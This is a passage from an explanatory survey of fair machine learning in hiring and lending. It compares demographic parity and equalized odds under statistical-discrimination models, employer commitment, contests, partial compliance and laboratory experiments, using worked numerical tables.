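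The same researchers later published *The Cost of Fairness* (Shimao, Komiyama and Khern-am-nuai, 2019), on the economic effects of fairness-aware machine learning. *Strategic Best-Response Fairness Framework for Fair Machine Learning* (Shimao, Khern-Am-Nuai and colleagues, 2025) sets out a theoretical test. An algorithm is fair under this test if groups that start out identical and face identical payoffs end up behaving identically, even when the algorithm learned from biased data. The test addresses the skill gap and does not measure total welfare. The 2025 paper's reference list includes neither the 2018 simulation nor the NLSY97.

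*Addressing Fairness in Machine Learning Predictions* says that algorithms based on equalized odds reduce differences in behavior, but considers them unusable in many practical settings and proposes a different class of algorithms. According to Burke in *Overcoming Bias in AI Technologies*, this alternative suppresses the links between race or gender and the other variables in the data, and may select fewer people from disadvantaged groups than demographic parity would.

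Two recent studies address related questions. *Algorithmic Tradeoffs in Fair Lending* (2025) found in a simulation that demographic parity generally cost a lender more than equal opportunity. However, the lender lost money with every model tested, assuming a 10% interest rate and a 70% loss on default, so the study compared only the sizes of losses. *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* (2026) used credit scores of white and Black Americans in a model where each round of decisions changes the population in the next round. The decision maker lost little by meeting the fairness constraint, but that constraint applied to group averages, which neither demographic parity nor equalized odds restricts directly.

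## Does it matter whether the employer commits to its cutoffs in advance?

In Coate and Loury's model, employers choose their cutoffs after applicants have trained, so they take skill rates as given. An employer could instead announce its cutoffs before anyone trains, choosing them to account for how applicants will respond. Economists call this commitment. It can close a self-fulfilling gap without any fairness rule.

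In the running example, an employer large enough that applicants plan around its policy could do this by announcing that it will hire applicants from B with unclear results. It would have no reason to break its promise, because hiring them is profitable once 56% of B has trained.

Some promises are harder to keep. If the job is worth 0.60 to workers instead of 0.70, an employer that reacts accepts only those who pass, while one that commits does better by accepting unclear results too:

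| Either group, averages per member | Employer reacts | Employer commits |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets the job | Pass only | Pass or unclear |
| Skill rate | 42% | 48% |
| Employer's profit | 0.294 | 0.324 |
| Workers' gain after training costs | 0.088 | 0.235 |
| Total welfare per head | 0.382 | 0.559 |

Once 48% have trained, the employer could raise its profit to 0.336 by breaking its promise and hiring only those who pass. Applicants who foresee this will not believe the announcement, and only 42% will train. The employer therefore needs a reason to keep its promise, such as a reputation it doesn't want to lose. Neither fairness rule would provide one, because an employer that breaks its promise to both groups still treats them equally.

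Commitment also changes the case against demographic parity. An employer that committed to accepting applicants with passing or unclear results, but never those who failed, would avoid the patronizing equilibrium. It would hire 64.8% of each group, which satisfies parity. The regulator would have to judge the employer on applicants who knew the cutoffs when they decided whether to train, because hiring rates would still differ by 5.6 points among those who had already trained.

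Equalized odds is easier to promise in advance than demographic parity. Penn and Patty point out that a decision rule's error rates do not depend on how many people in a group comply (here, by training), whereas the share of accepted people who are qualified does. A group's hiring rate also depends on how many of its members train, so an employer cannot promise equal hiring rates without predicting that number.

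### Why group membership distorts incentives

An employer that doesn't commit to its cutoffs in advance uses an applicant's group as evidence of skill. Of two applicants with the same unclear test result, only the one from group A gets the job. The employer treats them differently because of what other members of their groups did, which neither applicant can change.

Using this evidence helps the employer choose among people who have already trained, but it weakens the incentive to train in B.

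Jung, Kannan and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Prediction with Endogenous Behavior*, study a decision-maker that commits. Their main case is a court that wants to minimize crime. People from two groups decide whether to commit a crime, and the groups may differ in their alternatives, such as access to legal work. The court sees noisy evidence about each person and announces in advance what evidence it will convict on. Here the TPR is the share of offenders it convicts, and the FPR is the share of innocent people it convicts. The argument has five steps:

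1. A person commits a crime if the gain over the legal alternative, divided by the penalty, is at least TPR − FPR.
2. A larger difference between the two rates therefore never increases crime in a group, whatever its members' alternatives are.
3. The court can set each group's cutoff separately, so it minimizes total crime by making TPR − FPR as large as possible in each group.
4. It does this by convicting on any evidence that is at least as common among offenders as among innocent people.
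5. This rule does not depend on anyone's alternatives. If crime produces the same evidence in both groups, the court uses the same cutoff for both, and their error rates are equal.

Jung and colleagues say that their argument also applies to employment. An employer that wanted as many people as possible to train would hire applicants with any score that is at least as common among skilled applicants as among unskilled ones. In the example, it would accept passes and unclear results from both groups, even if B's training costs ranged up to 1.2 instead of 1. The error rates would match, but fewer people in B would train, so the hiring rates would be 64.8% for A and 57.3% for B. The rule that leads the most people to train would therefore satisfy equalized odds but violate demographic parity.

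It would also violate a standard that many researchers recommend, which is to accept everyone whose estimated chance of being qualified exceeds a common threshold. That standard is best when behavior is fixed. Here the employer breaks even at a 60% chance of being skilled but would accept applicants from B at 57%, taking a small loss on these hires to keep up the incentive to train.

Jung and colleagues add that equal error rates are easier to check than a common threshold, because a regulator doesn't have to identify the people who barely met it. That advantage is smaller in hiring, where nobody usually learns how skilled the rejected applicants were.

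### More effort is not always more profit or welfare

The court in this argument cares only about the amount of crime and gives no weight to the innocent people it convicts. An employer that commits to cutoffs to maximize profit may choose different ones.

If B's training costs range up to 1.2, such an employer still accepts unclear results from B, because this raises its profit per B applicant from 0.286 to 0.307. It therefore satisfies equalized odds voluntarily. But if B's costs range up to 1.4, it would earn 0.220 per B applicant by accepting unclear results and 0.245 by rejecting them. It then hires only the B applicants who pass, even though this lowers B's skill rate from 40% to 35%. Commitment leads to equal error rates only if the employer mainly aims to encourage effort or the groups' costs are fairly similar.

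The rule that produces the most effort can also reduce total welfare. If the employer in the original example loses 5 on each unskilled hire instead of 1.5, accepting applicants with unclear results still raises the skill rate from 49% to 56%. But total welfare falls from 0.463 to 0.417 per head, because the losses from additional unskilled hires exceed the gains from the extra training and jobs.

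Commitment can even make discrimination easier to sustain, as Echenique and Li show in a model where two workers compete for one promotion. When information about the workers is moderately hard to get, an employer that does not commit in advance cannot get both to work hard. An employer that commits may be able to do so by choosing an evaluation that gives one worker just enough reason to work hard and the other more than enough. Many countries forbid employers to commit to discriminatory practices, but these bans do not prevent discrimination that arises from expectations alone.

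### When the score is better for one group

The argument for equal error rates requires the score to depend only on what a person did, not on their group. Jung and colleagues also examine the case where the score does depend on group. A decision-maker that wants to maximize effort still makes TPR − FPR as large as possible in each group, but that maximum may differ between groups.

In the earlier example, where the test is noisier for B, the largest difference is 80 points in A and 50 in B. The employer reaches both differences by hiring as it would under equal opportunity, with a higher FPR in B. To equalize the incentives, it would have to weaken A's incentive until only 35% of A trained, the same share as in B.

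Jung and colleagues prove that, for a family of score distributions that includes the bell curve, equalizing only one of the two error rates leads to less crime than equalizing incentives, but more than the best unconstrained rule. They do not rank equalized odds, but it can do no better than equalizing incentives, because groups with the same TPR and FPR always have the same incentive. The rule that does best when the score is equally informative about each group therefore ranks at or near the bottom when it is not, which is consistent with the welfare losses from unequal test accuracy.

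The best rule can produce different error rates for two groups even when the score is equally useful for both. In one of their examples, the distributions of evidence in the two groups are mirror images. The best rule gives both groups the same incentive to invest, but one group has more false positives and the other has more false negatives.

The decision-maker may not see evidence on everyone. In another extension, police choose how often to inspect each group, and the court can convict only people they inspect. The court should then equalize error rates among the people inspected. The incentive to obey the law can still differ between the groups, because it equals a group's inspection rate times the difference between its true and false positive rates (TPR − FPR).

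Jung and colleagues conclude that if the rule that best encourages effort has unequal error rates, the problem lies in the evidence. They recommend addressing that problem before imposing a fairness constraint on the decision.

### One rule for everyone or one for each group

*The Disparate Equilibria of Algorithmic Decision Making when Individuals Invest Rationally* studies an employer that doesn't commit to its cutoffs in advance. In each round, the employer picks the most profitable rule for applicants' current skill rates, and the next applicants decide whether to invest in skills based on that rule. The paper compares using one rule for everyone with using a separate rule for each group.

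Separate cutoffs are best when the employer can perfectly identify the skilled members of each group, but the score that divides skilled from unskilled differs between groups. Suppose groups A and B are equally large, training costs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the job is worth 0.5, and the employer loses as much on an unskilled hire as it gains on a skilled one. Scores run from 0 to 100. In A, everyone above 50 is skilled and everyone below is not, while in B the dividing line is 80. Scores are spread evenly on each side of the line.

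| Cutoff | A's skill rate | B's skill rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 for everyone | 50% | 31% |
| 80 for everyone | 20% | 50% |
| About 62 for everyone | 38% | 38% |
| 50 for A and 80 for B | 50% | 50% |

Only two of the three common cutoffs, 50 and 80, are stable. Separate cutoffs bring both groups to their highest possible skill rate. They also satisfy equalized odds and demographic parity, because the employer makes no errors and the skill rates are equal.

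A common rule may also never settle. In a version of the model with many traits, if a bad hire costs more than a good one earns, the employer adopts the rule that best screens the group with fewer skilled members. More people in that group then train, so the employer switches to the rule that best screens the other group, and the cycle repeats.

If the score is noisy within each group, separate rules can trap a group at a low skill rate. In the running example, B is trapped this way, and a common cutoff would free it. According to the paper, subsidizing training creates a better equilibrium even with a noisy score.

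Its simulation uses data on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003 and assumes borrowers can pay to become able to repay. When these costs were evenly spread, separate rules raised the share of white and Asian borrowers able to repay and lowered the share of Black and Hispanic borrowers, in each case by less than three percentage points.

The differences were much larger when costs clustered around two values. In simulations with only Asian and Hispanic borrowers, if the share able to repay started very low or very high, one group ended far below the level it would have reached under a common rule. The researchers chose these costs so that a group would have several equilibria, so the simulation illustrates that separate rules can do serious harm, but not how often they would. They also warn that their assumptions may not be realistic for credit.

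### Can an employer that plans ahead satisfy both rules?

Equalized odds and demographic parity are compatible if the groups have equal skill rates. In *Algorithmic Fairness in Performative Policy Learning*, Somerstep, Ritov and Sun (2024) ask whether an employer that foresees how applicants will respond can equalize those rates.

The analysis begins with a single interview score. Each worker starts with some level of skill and can raise it, at a cost that grows with the square of the improvement. More skill makes a worker more likely to be productive, and productive workers tend to score higher. The employer sets a cutoff for each group. The groups differ only in that group A either starts out more skilled or can improve at lower cost.

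Somerstep and colleagues prove that the employer cannot equalize both the error rates and the share of productive workers between groups A and B. Equal error rates require the same cutoff for both groups, so B, which started behind, stays behind. To catch up, B would need a stronger incentive than A, but changing B's cutoff to provide one would make the error rates unequal.

An employer that measures many skills has more options if workers can improve some of those skills but not others. The weight it puts on a learnable skill affects how hard people work at it, while the weight on a fixed skill affects only who gets the job. The employer can therefore use the learnable skills to close the gap and the fixed ones to equalize the error rates. Somerstep and colleagues prove that some set of weights achieves both equalized odds and demographic parity if there are enough skills, skills follow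 bell curves and the cost of effort is quadratic.

This solution is legally and ethically difficult because the employer generally has to weight the same skill differently for A and B. Two applicants with identical interview results may therefore have different chances of getting the job. Somerstep and colleagues consider the groups fairly treated because their hiring and error rates match, but a rejected applicant might disagree.

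The employer must also know how applicants will respond. In a simulation where group B had lower starting skills and higher costs, the method met the fairness conditions almost exactly for the workers whose data it used, but less closely for new workers. The proofs establish only that such a policy exists, and it could still lower total welfare.

### Do short-term losses pay off later?

Two papers from 2026 study decision-makers whose choices change people over time. In both, a person's score rises after a success and falls after a failure, by fixed amounts. People do not choose whether to train, so the results concern the benefits of planning ahead, not incentives.

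In *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections*, the fairness constraint limits the difference between the groups' average scores after the decisions. People who are not selected keep their old scores. In a single round, meeting the constraint can eliminate nearly all of the decision-maker's profit. Suppose everyone in group A would succeed, while the decision-maker would only break even on people in group B. Selecting people from A is profitable but raises A's average score, so the decision-maker has to turn away nearly all of A to keep the averages close. The loss can be just as large when the groups' score distributions are almost identical.

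Over many rounds, the conflict largely disappears if the decision-maker selects everyone whose score it expects to rise, including some who are unprofitable at first. Their scores eventually reach the maximum, and from then on they are as profitable as anyone can be. In a 100-round simulation of a million people with artificial scores, this policy narrowed the gap and earned more than a policy that maximized immediate profit.

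The proofs need strong assumptions. One version assumes that the people selected almost never fail. The other assumes that the decision-maker tries each person many times before updating their score, and that everyone's score is expected to rise if they are selected. The paper also doesn't discount later profits, so an impatient employer would find the investment less attractive.

Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, look only one round ahead. Their lender uses current data to choose cutoffs, weighing its own losses against a measure of unfairness. They then apply the same cutoffs to the population after its scores have changed, and ask whether weighting fairness more heavily would have been better for both the lender and the borrowers.

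The answer depends on how the lender pursues fairness. If its goal is to help the worse-off group, it lowers that group's cutoff without raising anyone else's. Lending to applicants just below the break-even point costs it little, and those who repay become better customers. Those who default may fall below the cutoff, so the lender loses no more money on them. Both sides are then better off when the lender gives fairness some weight.

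If the goal is equal acceptance rates, as in demographic parity, the lender may also raise the cutoff for the better-off group and lose good customers. In a simulation using credit scores of white Americans (88% of the population) and Black Americans (12%), this loss outweighed the gain, and the lender did best by ignoring fairness.

When the lender instead aimed to help the worse-off group, the best weight on fairness depended on how much repayment raised a score. In each case below, a default lowered it by 150 points and a rejection by 50:

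| Rise in score after repayment | Smallest weight on fairness that no higher weight improves on for both sides | Cutoff for Black applicants at that weight |
|---|---|---|
| 37.5 | 0.09 | about 620 |
| 75 | 0.19 | about 580 |
| 150 | 0.27 | about 550 |

With no weight on fairness, the cutoff for Black applicants was about 655. The comparison leaves out the lender's first-round losses from accepting people below its break-even point. Those losses are small near the break-even point but grow as the cutoff falls, so the best weights would be lower if the lender counted both rounds.

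Valdrighi and colleagues also show that the result depends on how the lender measures its losses. They simulated a case in which scores could only fall, and only after a default. When the lender counted every wrong decision as a loss, it appeared to benefit from accepting more Black applicants, even though their average chance of repaying fell. Many of those it accepted defaulted, so rejecting them in the next round counted as a correct decision. When the lender counted only profits and losses on the loans it made, the apparent benefit disappeared.

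## What changes when jobs are limited or several employers compete?

Employers in the running example hire everyone who reaches the cutoff, so hiring someone in B never takes a job from anyone in A. With a fixed number of vacancies, it does. If employers fill every vacancy with or without a rule, the total value of jobs to workers stays the same. A rule can then change total welfare only by changing employers' profit or training costs.

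Suppose employers have exactly as many jobs as they fill without a rule, enough for 63.3% of all applicants. Under demographic parity they hire 63.3% of each group instead of 64.8%, and this small reduction prevents the patronizing equilibrium. At first they have to hire only 10% of the failing applicants from B, instead of 13.7%, so the skill rate of B's next cohort rises to 50.4%. The skill rate keeps rising until nobody who fails gets a job. Equalized odds leads to the same outcome.

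| | No rule | Demographic parity | Equalized odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| B's skill rate, unlimited jobs | 49% | 44% | 56% |
| B's skill rate, fixed number of jobs | 49% | 55.7% | 55.7% |
| Total welfare, unlimited jobs | 0.712 | 0.713 | 0.725 |
| Total welfare, fixed number of jobs | 0.712 | 0.710 | 0.710 |

Both rules close the skill gap here, and both slightly lower total welfare. The gain from equalized odds in the original example came from extra jobs, which no longer exist. The overall share of skilled people hardly changes, because training in A falls by about as much as it rises in B. Training in A falls because applicants from A with unclear results are no longer sure of a job.

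### Effort in a contest

When applicants compete for a limited number of places, their effort also depends on how hard their rivals work. Emelianov, Gast and Loiseau (2022), in *Fairness in Selection Problems with Strategic Candidates*, model this as a contest. Each applicant chooses an effort m, which reduces their payoff by C × m² / 2, where C may differ between groups. An applicant's quality equals m plus luck. The employer sees m and a noisy estimate of quality, then hires a fixed share of applicants, choosing those it expects to be best.

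The main results are for jobs that are worth a great deal to applicants. If the job is worth V, nobody makes an effort that costs more than V, so the most anyone will do is about

largest worthwhile effort = √(2V / C)

Competition pushes one group's hiring threshold up to this limit. Some members of that group put in about that much effort and almost certainly get a job, while the rest put in almost none.

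If effort is equally hard for both groups, the group with noisier estimates works harder and gets more than its share of jobs. The employer puts less weight on a noisy estimate and more on the effort it can see, so effort is a safer investment for that group. This is the opposite of what Lundberg and Startz found for wages. But the result depends on the employer seeing effort directly, which it cannot do in Coate and Loury's model. Emelianov and colleagues note that most of these findings reverse when effort is hidden. When the job is worth little and places are few, the group with noisier estimates is again underrepresented.

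If effort costs one group more, that difference decides the outcome and noise hardly matters. With no rule, the group with lower costs takes every job if it is large enough to fill them, and the other group makes almost no effort. Demographic parity splits the contest in two, so that people compete only within their own group. The ratio of average efforts then becomes

average effort of B / average effort of A = √(C for A / C for B)

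If effort costs B 20% more, B's average effort is about 91% of A's.

The effect on the quality of hires depends on whether A can fill all the jobs by itself. The table below assumes that there are jobs for 30% of applicants and that C is four times as high for B, so the limit on worthwhile effort is half as high for B as for A. The table measures quality in units of A's limit. The last two rows follow from the equilibrium that Emelianov and colleagues derive.

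| | A is 60% of applicants | A is 20% of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Average quality of hires, no rule | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Average quality of hires, parity | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Workers' gain per applicant after effort costs, no rule | 0 | 0.15 × V |
| Workers' gain per applicant after effort costs, parity | 0 | 0 |

When A is large, parity replaces some of its members with people from B who invest less in skills, and quality falls by 20%. As long as A is the majority, parity cuts quality by at most half, however large the difference in costs. When A is small, parity raises quality because members of A have to compete with each other, whereas with no rule they only have to beat applicants from B, which is easy for them.

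Parity looks worse for total welfare than for quality. In the first column, B's workers get jobs but spend the jobs' full value on effort, so employers lose and workers gain nothing. In the second column, parity doubles the total cost of effort, which eliminates everything members of A used to gain. This loss grows in proportion to V, while the gain in quality grows only with the square root of V. If the job is valuable enough, parity lowers total welfare even where it improves the workforce.

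These results assume that the contest reaches an equilibrium. In simulations where applicants reacted only to the previous round's threshold, it never did. Both groups raised their effort until first one and then the other dropped out, after which the cycle began again. Average effort was higher than in equilibrium.

### When one group expects less from the job

Groups may also differ in how much they think a job is worth, for example because one expects lower pay. *Strategic Costs of Perceived Bias in Fair Selection* (Celis, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studies a contest in which selection is accurate and treats everyone alike. In the simplest version, the value people place on being selected ranges from 0 to 1 in group A and from 0 to some lower maximum in group B. In a large population, everyone who values a place above a threshold common to both groups works just hard enough to get one,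 and everyone else makes no effort.

Small differences in how much the groups value a place can then exclude one of them. If A and B are equally large, B's values are 20% lower and only 10% of all applicants can get a place, nobody in B tries, because the fifth of A that values a place at more than 0.8 is enough to fill all the places.

Celis and colleagues apply the model to the 2024 entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology, in which 28.9% of 139,180 men and 19.4% of 41,020 women qualified. The model reproduces these rates if women value qualifying 88% as much as men do. They get this figure by assuming that perceived value explains the whole gap, and they have no independent evidence on what candidates expected or how much they prepared.

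Demographic parity here means selecting the same share of each group, which gives women a lower threshold and raises their average effort. With the exam figures, the model's formulas imply that this rise would be 25%, while men's average effort would fall by 5%. The average quality of those selected would rise by 0.3%, but the combined gain of all candidates, after accounting for their effort, would fall by 3.5% because places would move to people who value them less.

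This last result reverses if a place is worth the same to both groups and women simply underestimate its value. The combined gain then rises by 0.7%, and parity benefits candidates as a whole and the institutions. Whether parity lowers total welfare in this model therefore depends on whether women's lower expectations are correct.

### Searching for a limited number of hires

Employers with few vacancies often interview candidates one at a time and stop when another interview isn't worth it. *Markovian Search with Ex-Ante Constraints* derives the best way to do this under demographic parity. The employer adds a fixed amount to the value of every candidate in one group, subtracts the same amount from the value of every candidate in the other, and then searches as it normally would. This doesn't change the order of candidates within either group.

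The study's simulations put a number on the cost. They vary the number of jobs and how strongly the interviews underrate B. The estimate for moderate bias comes from a case with these features:

- 60 candidates, half from each group, with true quality drawn in the same way for both;
- an interview cost of between 3 and 6 per candidate, when the average candidate's true quality is above 30;
- up to 20 hires;
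- interview results that show the full quality of candidates from A but only 70% of the quality of candidates from B.

Parity lowered the employer's utility by less than 6%, where utility is the sum of the hires' interview results minus the cost of interviews. The loss was small even though, without parity, the employer would have hired about 10 more people from group A than from group B.

Parity raised the employer's utility, as measured by the candidates' true quality, because it partly corrected the interviews' bias against B. When the bias was very strong, though, an employer bound by strict parity might leave some jobs empty. A lower quota avoided most of that loss.

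The 6% is a cost to the employer, not to society. If the employer fills all its jobs either way, workers as a whole neither gain nor lose, so the change in total welfare about equals the change in profit in money terms. The estimate suggests that parity costs the employer little, or even raises profit, when interviews underrate a group that is just as good. It is of little use for Coate and Loury's problem, in which B is actually less skilled, because the simulated candidates do not choose whether to train.

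### When wages adjust

Coate and Loury hold wages fixed, so nothing that happens in B affects A. Fang and Moro's survey describes a 2004 model by Moro and Norman that drops this assumption. In their model, firms need people in both complex and simple jobs, and skilled workers become more valuable when they are scarce. If few people in B train, skilled workers in A earn more, so more people in A train. Identical groups can end up in different positions even if a single group would have only one equilibrium. The better-off group also has a material interest in keeping the gap.

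Now a rule that helps B also hurts A. Suppose the groups in the running example are equally large and the value of a skilled job falls by 0.01 for each percentage point increase in the overall skill rate. With skill rates of 56% in A and 49% in B, the job is worth 0.70, as before. If equalized odds brings B up to A's cutoff, the job's value falls to 0.68 and both groups settle at 54.4%. B's skill rate rises by 5.4 points instead of 7, and A's falls by 1.6 points even though employers treat A's members exactly as before.

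Lower pay for skilled work weakens the incentive to train, so either rule adds less skill than the fixed-wage model predicts. The lower pay does not itself reduce total welfare, but it explains why A's workers might oppose a rule that raises the total.

Norman argued in a 2003 paper, which Fang and Moro also review, that unequal treatment can raise output. If only one group specializes in skilled work, group membership becomes a better guide to who is skilled, so fewer people end up in the wrong job. But people with high training costs in the favored group then have to train, while people with low costs in the other group do not.

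The two effects can balance in an extreme case with two equally large groups, the same test and costs as in the running example, and enough skilled jobs for half of all applicants.

| Averages per applicant | Half of each group trains | All of A and nobody in B trains |
|---|---|---|
| Employers' profit | 0.350 | 0.500 |
| Cost of training | 0.125 | 0.250 |
| Profit minus training cost | 0.225 | 0.250 |

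The number of jobs is the same in both columns, so the job's value to workers does not affect the comparison. Specialization doubles the cost of training but still yields higher total welfare, because employers no longer hire anyone unskilled. A market could not sustain this exact arrangement, since members of A would get the job whether or not they trained. Where a milder version is possible, demographic parity and equalized odds both prevent it, so they reduce welfare by more. The gain from specializing is small here, however, and all the skilled jobs go to A. A more accurate test would shrink the gain further, since employers would make fewer mistakes even without specialization.

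### When only some employers comply

A single employer that relaxes its cutoff for B loses money and hardly changes anyone's incentive to train. But equalized odds does not need every employer. If chance matches applicants with employers, as in Coate and Loury's model, and a share k of employers accepts unclear results from B, then

B's incentive to invest = 0.49 + 0.07 × k

Once k exceeds one seventh, more than half of B trains, and the remaining employers find it profitable to accept unclear results too. A minority of employers can therefore raise the share of B that trains to 56%.

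Demographic parity has no such tipping point in the example. Employers that comply hire some of the B applicants who fail the test, so even limited compliance weakens B's incentive to train. If half of employers comply, B's skill rate falls from 49% to 48.4%, and if all comply, it falls to 44%. Partial compliance avoids most of parity's harm to skills, but it never leads the other employers to change.

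The analysis is more complicated when applicants can choose where to apply. *Fair Machine Learning Under Partial Compliance* (Dai, Fazelpour and Lipton, 2021) simulates a market with 50 employers. In every round, 1,250 new people arrive, each person looking for work applies to one employer, and each employer hires 10 people. Group B's scores average 0.3 standard deviations below group A's. With no fairness rule, people in B get jobs at about three quarters of the rate of people in A.

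Employers that comply with parity match B's share of their hires either to B's share of all applicants in the market (the global version) or to B's share of their own applicants (the local version). Applicants keep shifting toward whichever kind of employer has been accepting more people from their group.

Under the global version, the first 80% of employers to comply closed only about half of the gap in hiring rates when B was a quarter of the population, and none of it when B was half. People from B moved to the complying employers and competed with each other for a fixed share of jobs there, while the other employers hired fewer and fewer people from B.

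The local version worked much faster. When B made up a quarter of the population, there was almost no effect if 20% of employers complied, but full parity if about 30% did. The tipping point lies near B's share of the population, probably because the complying employers then have enough jobs for B's entire proportional share. But the local version also led to segregation, since nearly everyone in B applied to complying employers and the others hired nobody from B.

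Dai and colleagues hold scores fixed and do not measure welfare, but their results affect the case for parity. Under the global version, complying employers give up preferred hires from the start, but B gets most of the benefit only when the last employers join. Partial compliance therefore increases the loss for each additional job that goes to B. Under the local version, that loss is smaller, unless segregation itself does harm, for example by cutting B's members off from useful contacts.

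Their simulations also show that compliance can be hard to detect. Under the global version, complying and non-complying employers accepted similar shares of their applicants from each group, because more people from B applied to the employers that favored them. An auditor who compared only those shares could conclude that the two kinds of employer behaved alike.

### When every employer complies separately

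A market may be unfair even if every firm in it complies with a fairness rule. *Fairness under Competition* (Gradwohl, Shapira and Tennenholtz, 2025) considers two lenders that each satisfy equal opportunity. A borrower needs only one of them to offer a loan, and the chance of that depends on whether the lenders make the same mistakes.

The argument carries over to hiring. Suppose two employers each hire 80% of skilled applicants and 10% of unskilled ones from both group A and group B, so each employer satisfies equalized odds. The employers use separate tests with independent errors for group A, but they use the same vendor's test for group B, so anyone in group B who fails with one employer also fails with the other.

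| Share with at least one offer | Group A, separate tests | Group B, shared test |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled applicants | 96% | 80% |
| Unskilled applicants | 19% | 10% |
| Difference | 77 points | 70 points |

Gradwohl and colleagues show that the gap among deserving applicants equals m × (1 − m) × the difference between the groups in how strongly the two lenders' decisions are correlated, where m is the share of deserving applicants that each lender wrongly rejects. Here the gap is 0.2 × 0.8 × 1, or 16 percentage points. The same gap appears if errors are independent but members of B can apply to only one of the two employers. More accurate tests reduce the gap in both cases.

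The differences in the last row of the table determine applicants' incentive to train. Komiyama and Shimao's proof that equalized odds gives both groups the same skill rate relies on equal error rates in the market as a whole. In this example, a skilled job worth $10,000 gives members of A an incentive of $7,700 to train and members of B only $7,000, so a skill gap remains although every employer obeys the rule. B would have the stronger incentive if each employer hired 30% of unskilled applicants instead of 10%. The differences would then be 45 points for A and 50 for B, because a second independent chance would help unskilled applicants more than skilled ones. Where competition makes incentives unequal, equalized odds still imposes its costs on each employer but no longer guarantees equal skill rates.

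Making each decision-maker fairer can widen the gap between groups across the market. Gradwohl and colleagues tested this on about 890,000 loans from the platform Lending Club, treating people with and without a mortgage as the two groups. They trained simple prediction models for two competing lenders, adjusted each model toward equal opportunity, and compared the market-wide gap before and after. With 300 training examples, the adjustment widened the gap in more than three quarters of runs in which both lenders served everyone. With 100,000 examples, it did so in 16% to 30% of them. The gaps could be very small. In one run highlighted in the paper, the gap grew from 0.02 to 0.44 percentage points.

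## Do real applicants respond as the models assume?

The welfare comparisons so far assume that applicants know their chances of being hired and train only if the expected gain covers the cost. In laboratory experiments, people train much more often and respond less to changes in hiring rules than the models predict. The evidence that demographic parity discourages training is mixed.

### Equal hiring rates in the laboratory

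Kidd, Carlin and Pot (2008), in *Experimenting with affirmative action*, tested Coate and Loury's model with people as workers and a computer as the employer. The subjects trained more than the patronizing equilibrium predicts. In an earlier version of the study, Carlin and colleagues attributed this to a certainty effect, in which people give extra weight to outcomes they can be sure of. Under the quota, everyone who trains is sure to get the job.

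Feltovich, Gangadharan and Kidd (2013), in *Implementation and removal of an affirmative-action quota*, added the case in which parity should lower B's skill rate. Their 90 subjects, students at Deakin University in Melbourne, all played members of group B. The experiment ran as follows:

1. In each round, subjects learned their cost of training, drawn at random from 0 to 100 points, and decided whether to pay it.
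2. The computer then drew ten test results for each subject (pass, unclear or fail, as in the running example) and decided each time whether to assign the better job, which paid 100 points more.
3. For ten rounds, the computer applied a strict cutoff. For the next 15, it had to hire B at A's rate, if necessary by hiring people who failed. The last ten rounds had no quota.

Subjects saw only that their chances of getting the better job had changed, and heard nothing about discrimination or quotas. Thirty subjects faced each of three sets of payoffs and test accuracies. The table shows how often they trained, with the model's prediction in parentheses.

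| What the model predicts under the quota | Before the quota | During the quota | After the quota |
|---|---|---|---|
| B catches up with A | 45% (10%) | 51% (40%) | 48% (40%) |
| B improves but stays behind | 41% (10%) | 36% (20%) | 31% (10%) |
| B falls further behind | 59% (40%) | 46% (20%) | 48% (40%) |

The third case resembles the running example because the skill rates without a rule, 80% for A and 40% for B, add up to more than 100%.

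Subjects trained too much in every phase. In the first two cases, training initially raised the chance of getting the better job by 10 percentage points, so it was worth at most 10 points. Subjects still trained more than 40% of the time. The certainty effect cannot explain this, since most who trained did not get the job. Feltovich and colleagues suggest that subjects may have been too optimistic, or may have tried harder because the situation was new or someone was watching.

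Subjects trained less often as they gained experience, but usually still more often than predicted. Outside the laboratory, people choose a career or a degree only a few times, so the early rounds may be as good a guide to their behavior as the late ones.

Excess training would weaken a self-fulfilling gap. In the running example, group B leaves its lower equilibrium if the share of its members who train exceeds what the incentive justifies by just over one percentage point. This could not happen in the experiment before the quota, because the computer kept its strict cutoff no matter how many subjects trained.

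Training fell from 59% to 46% in the third case, but it is unclear whether the quota discouraged it. The drop is significant when the estimate adjusts only for training costs, but the effect disappears when the estimate also allows for the gradual decline from round to round. However, this second estimate is so imprecise that, from the fifth round on, it is compatible with both no effect and the predicted drop of 20 points.

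The results after the quota ended are somewhat better evidence of discouragement. In the third case, training rose from 38% in the last three rounds of the quota to 50% in the last three rounds of the experiment, despite the general decline. Training also rose at first in the other two cases, which suggests that any change of rules prompted some extra effort, but a significant increase lasted only in the third case.

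The excess training also made the quota less discouraging, because the computer hired fewer of the people who failed when more subjects trained. At the predicted training rate of 20%, it would have hired 75% of them. At the actual rate of 46%, it needed to hire only about 63%, which left enough incentive to justify training about 30% of the time.

### Subsidies for hiring the disadvantaged group

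In *Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action in the Lab*, Dianat, Echenique and Yariv (2021) ran a hiring experiment with 268 participants in 15 sessions at the University of California, Irvine. Half played firms, and the rest played "green" or "purple" workers. In each round, a worker decided whether to train while a firm decided whether to hire, seeing only the worker's color and no test result. Training was worthwhile only if the worker was at least two-thirds sure of getting the job, and hiring was worthwhile only if the firm was at least two-thirds sure that the worker had trained.

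Each session had four stages:

1. For ten rounds, training cost green workers 200 tokens and purple workers 600, so it never paid for purple workers.
2. For ten rounds, training cost everyone 200 tokens.
3. For ten or 20 rounds, firms received a subsidy of 200 or 900 tokens for each purple worker they hired.
4. For ten rounds, there was no subsidy.

The subsidy resembles the implicit subsidy that demographic parity creates for hires from B, but it has no matching tax on hires from A. In the table, the first figure in each cell is for purple workers and the second is for green workers. The "before" column refers to the second stage, when training costs were already equal.

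| Subsidy | Outcome | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens, 10 rounds | Trained | 50% / 86% | 65% / 76% | 48% / 80% |
| | Hired | 52% / 89% | 70% / 73% | 42% / 72% |
| 900 tokens, 10 rounds | Trained | 58% / 89% | 69% / 78% | 59% / 83% |
| | Hired | 54% / 90% | 86% / 72% | 52% / 78% |
| 200 tokens, 20 rounds | Trained | 75% / 83% | 88% / 74% | 67% / 80% |
| | Hired | 63% / 83% | 85% / 69% | 63% / 71% |

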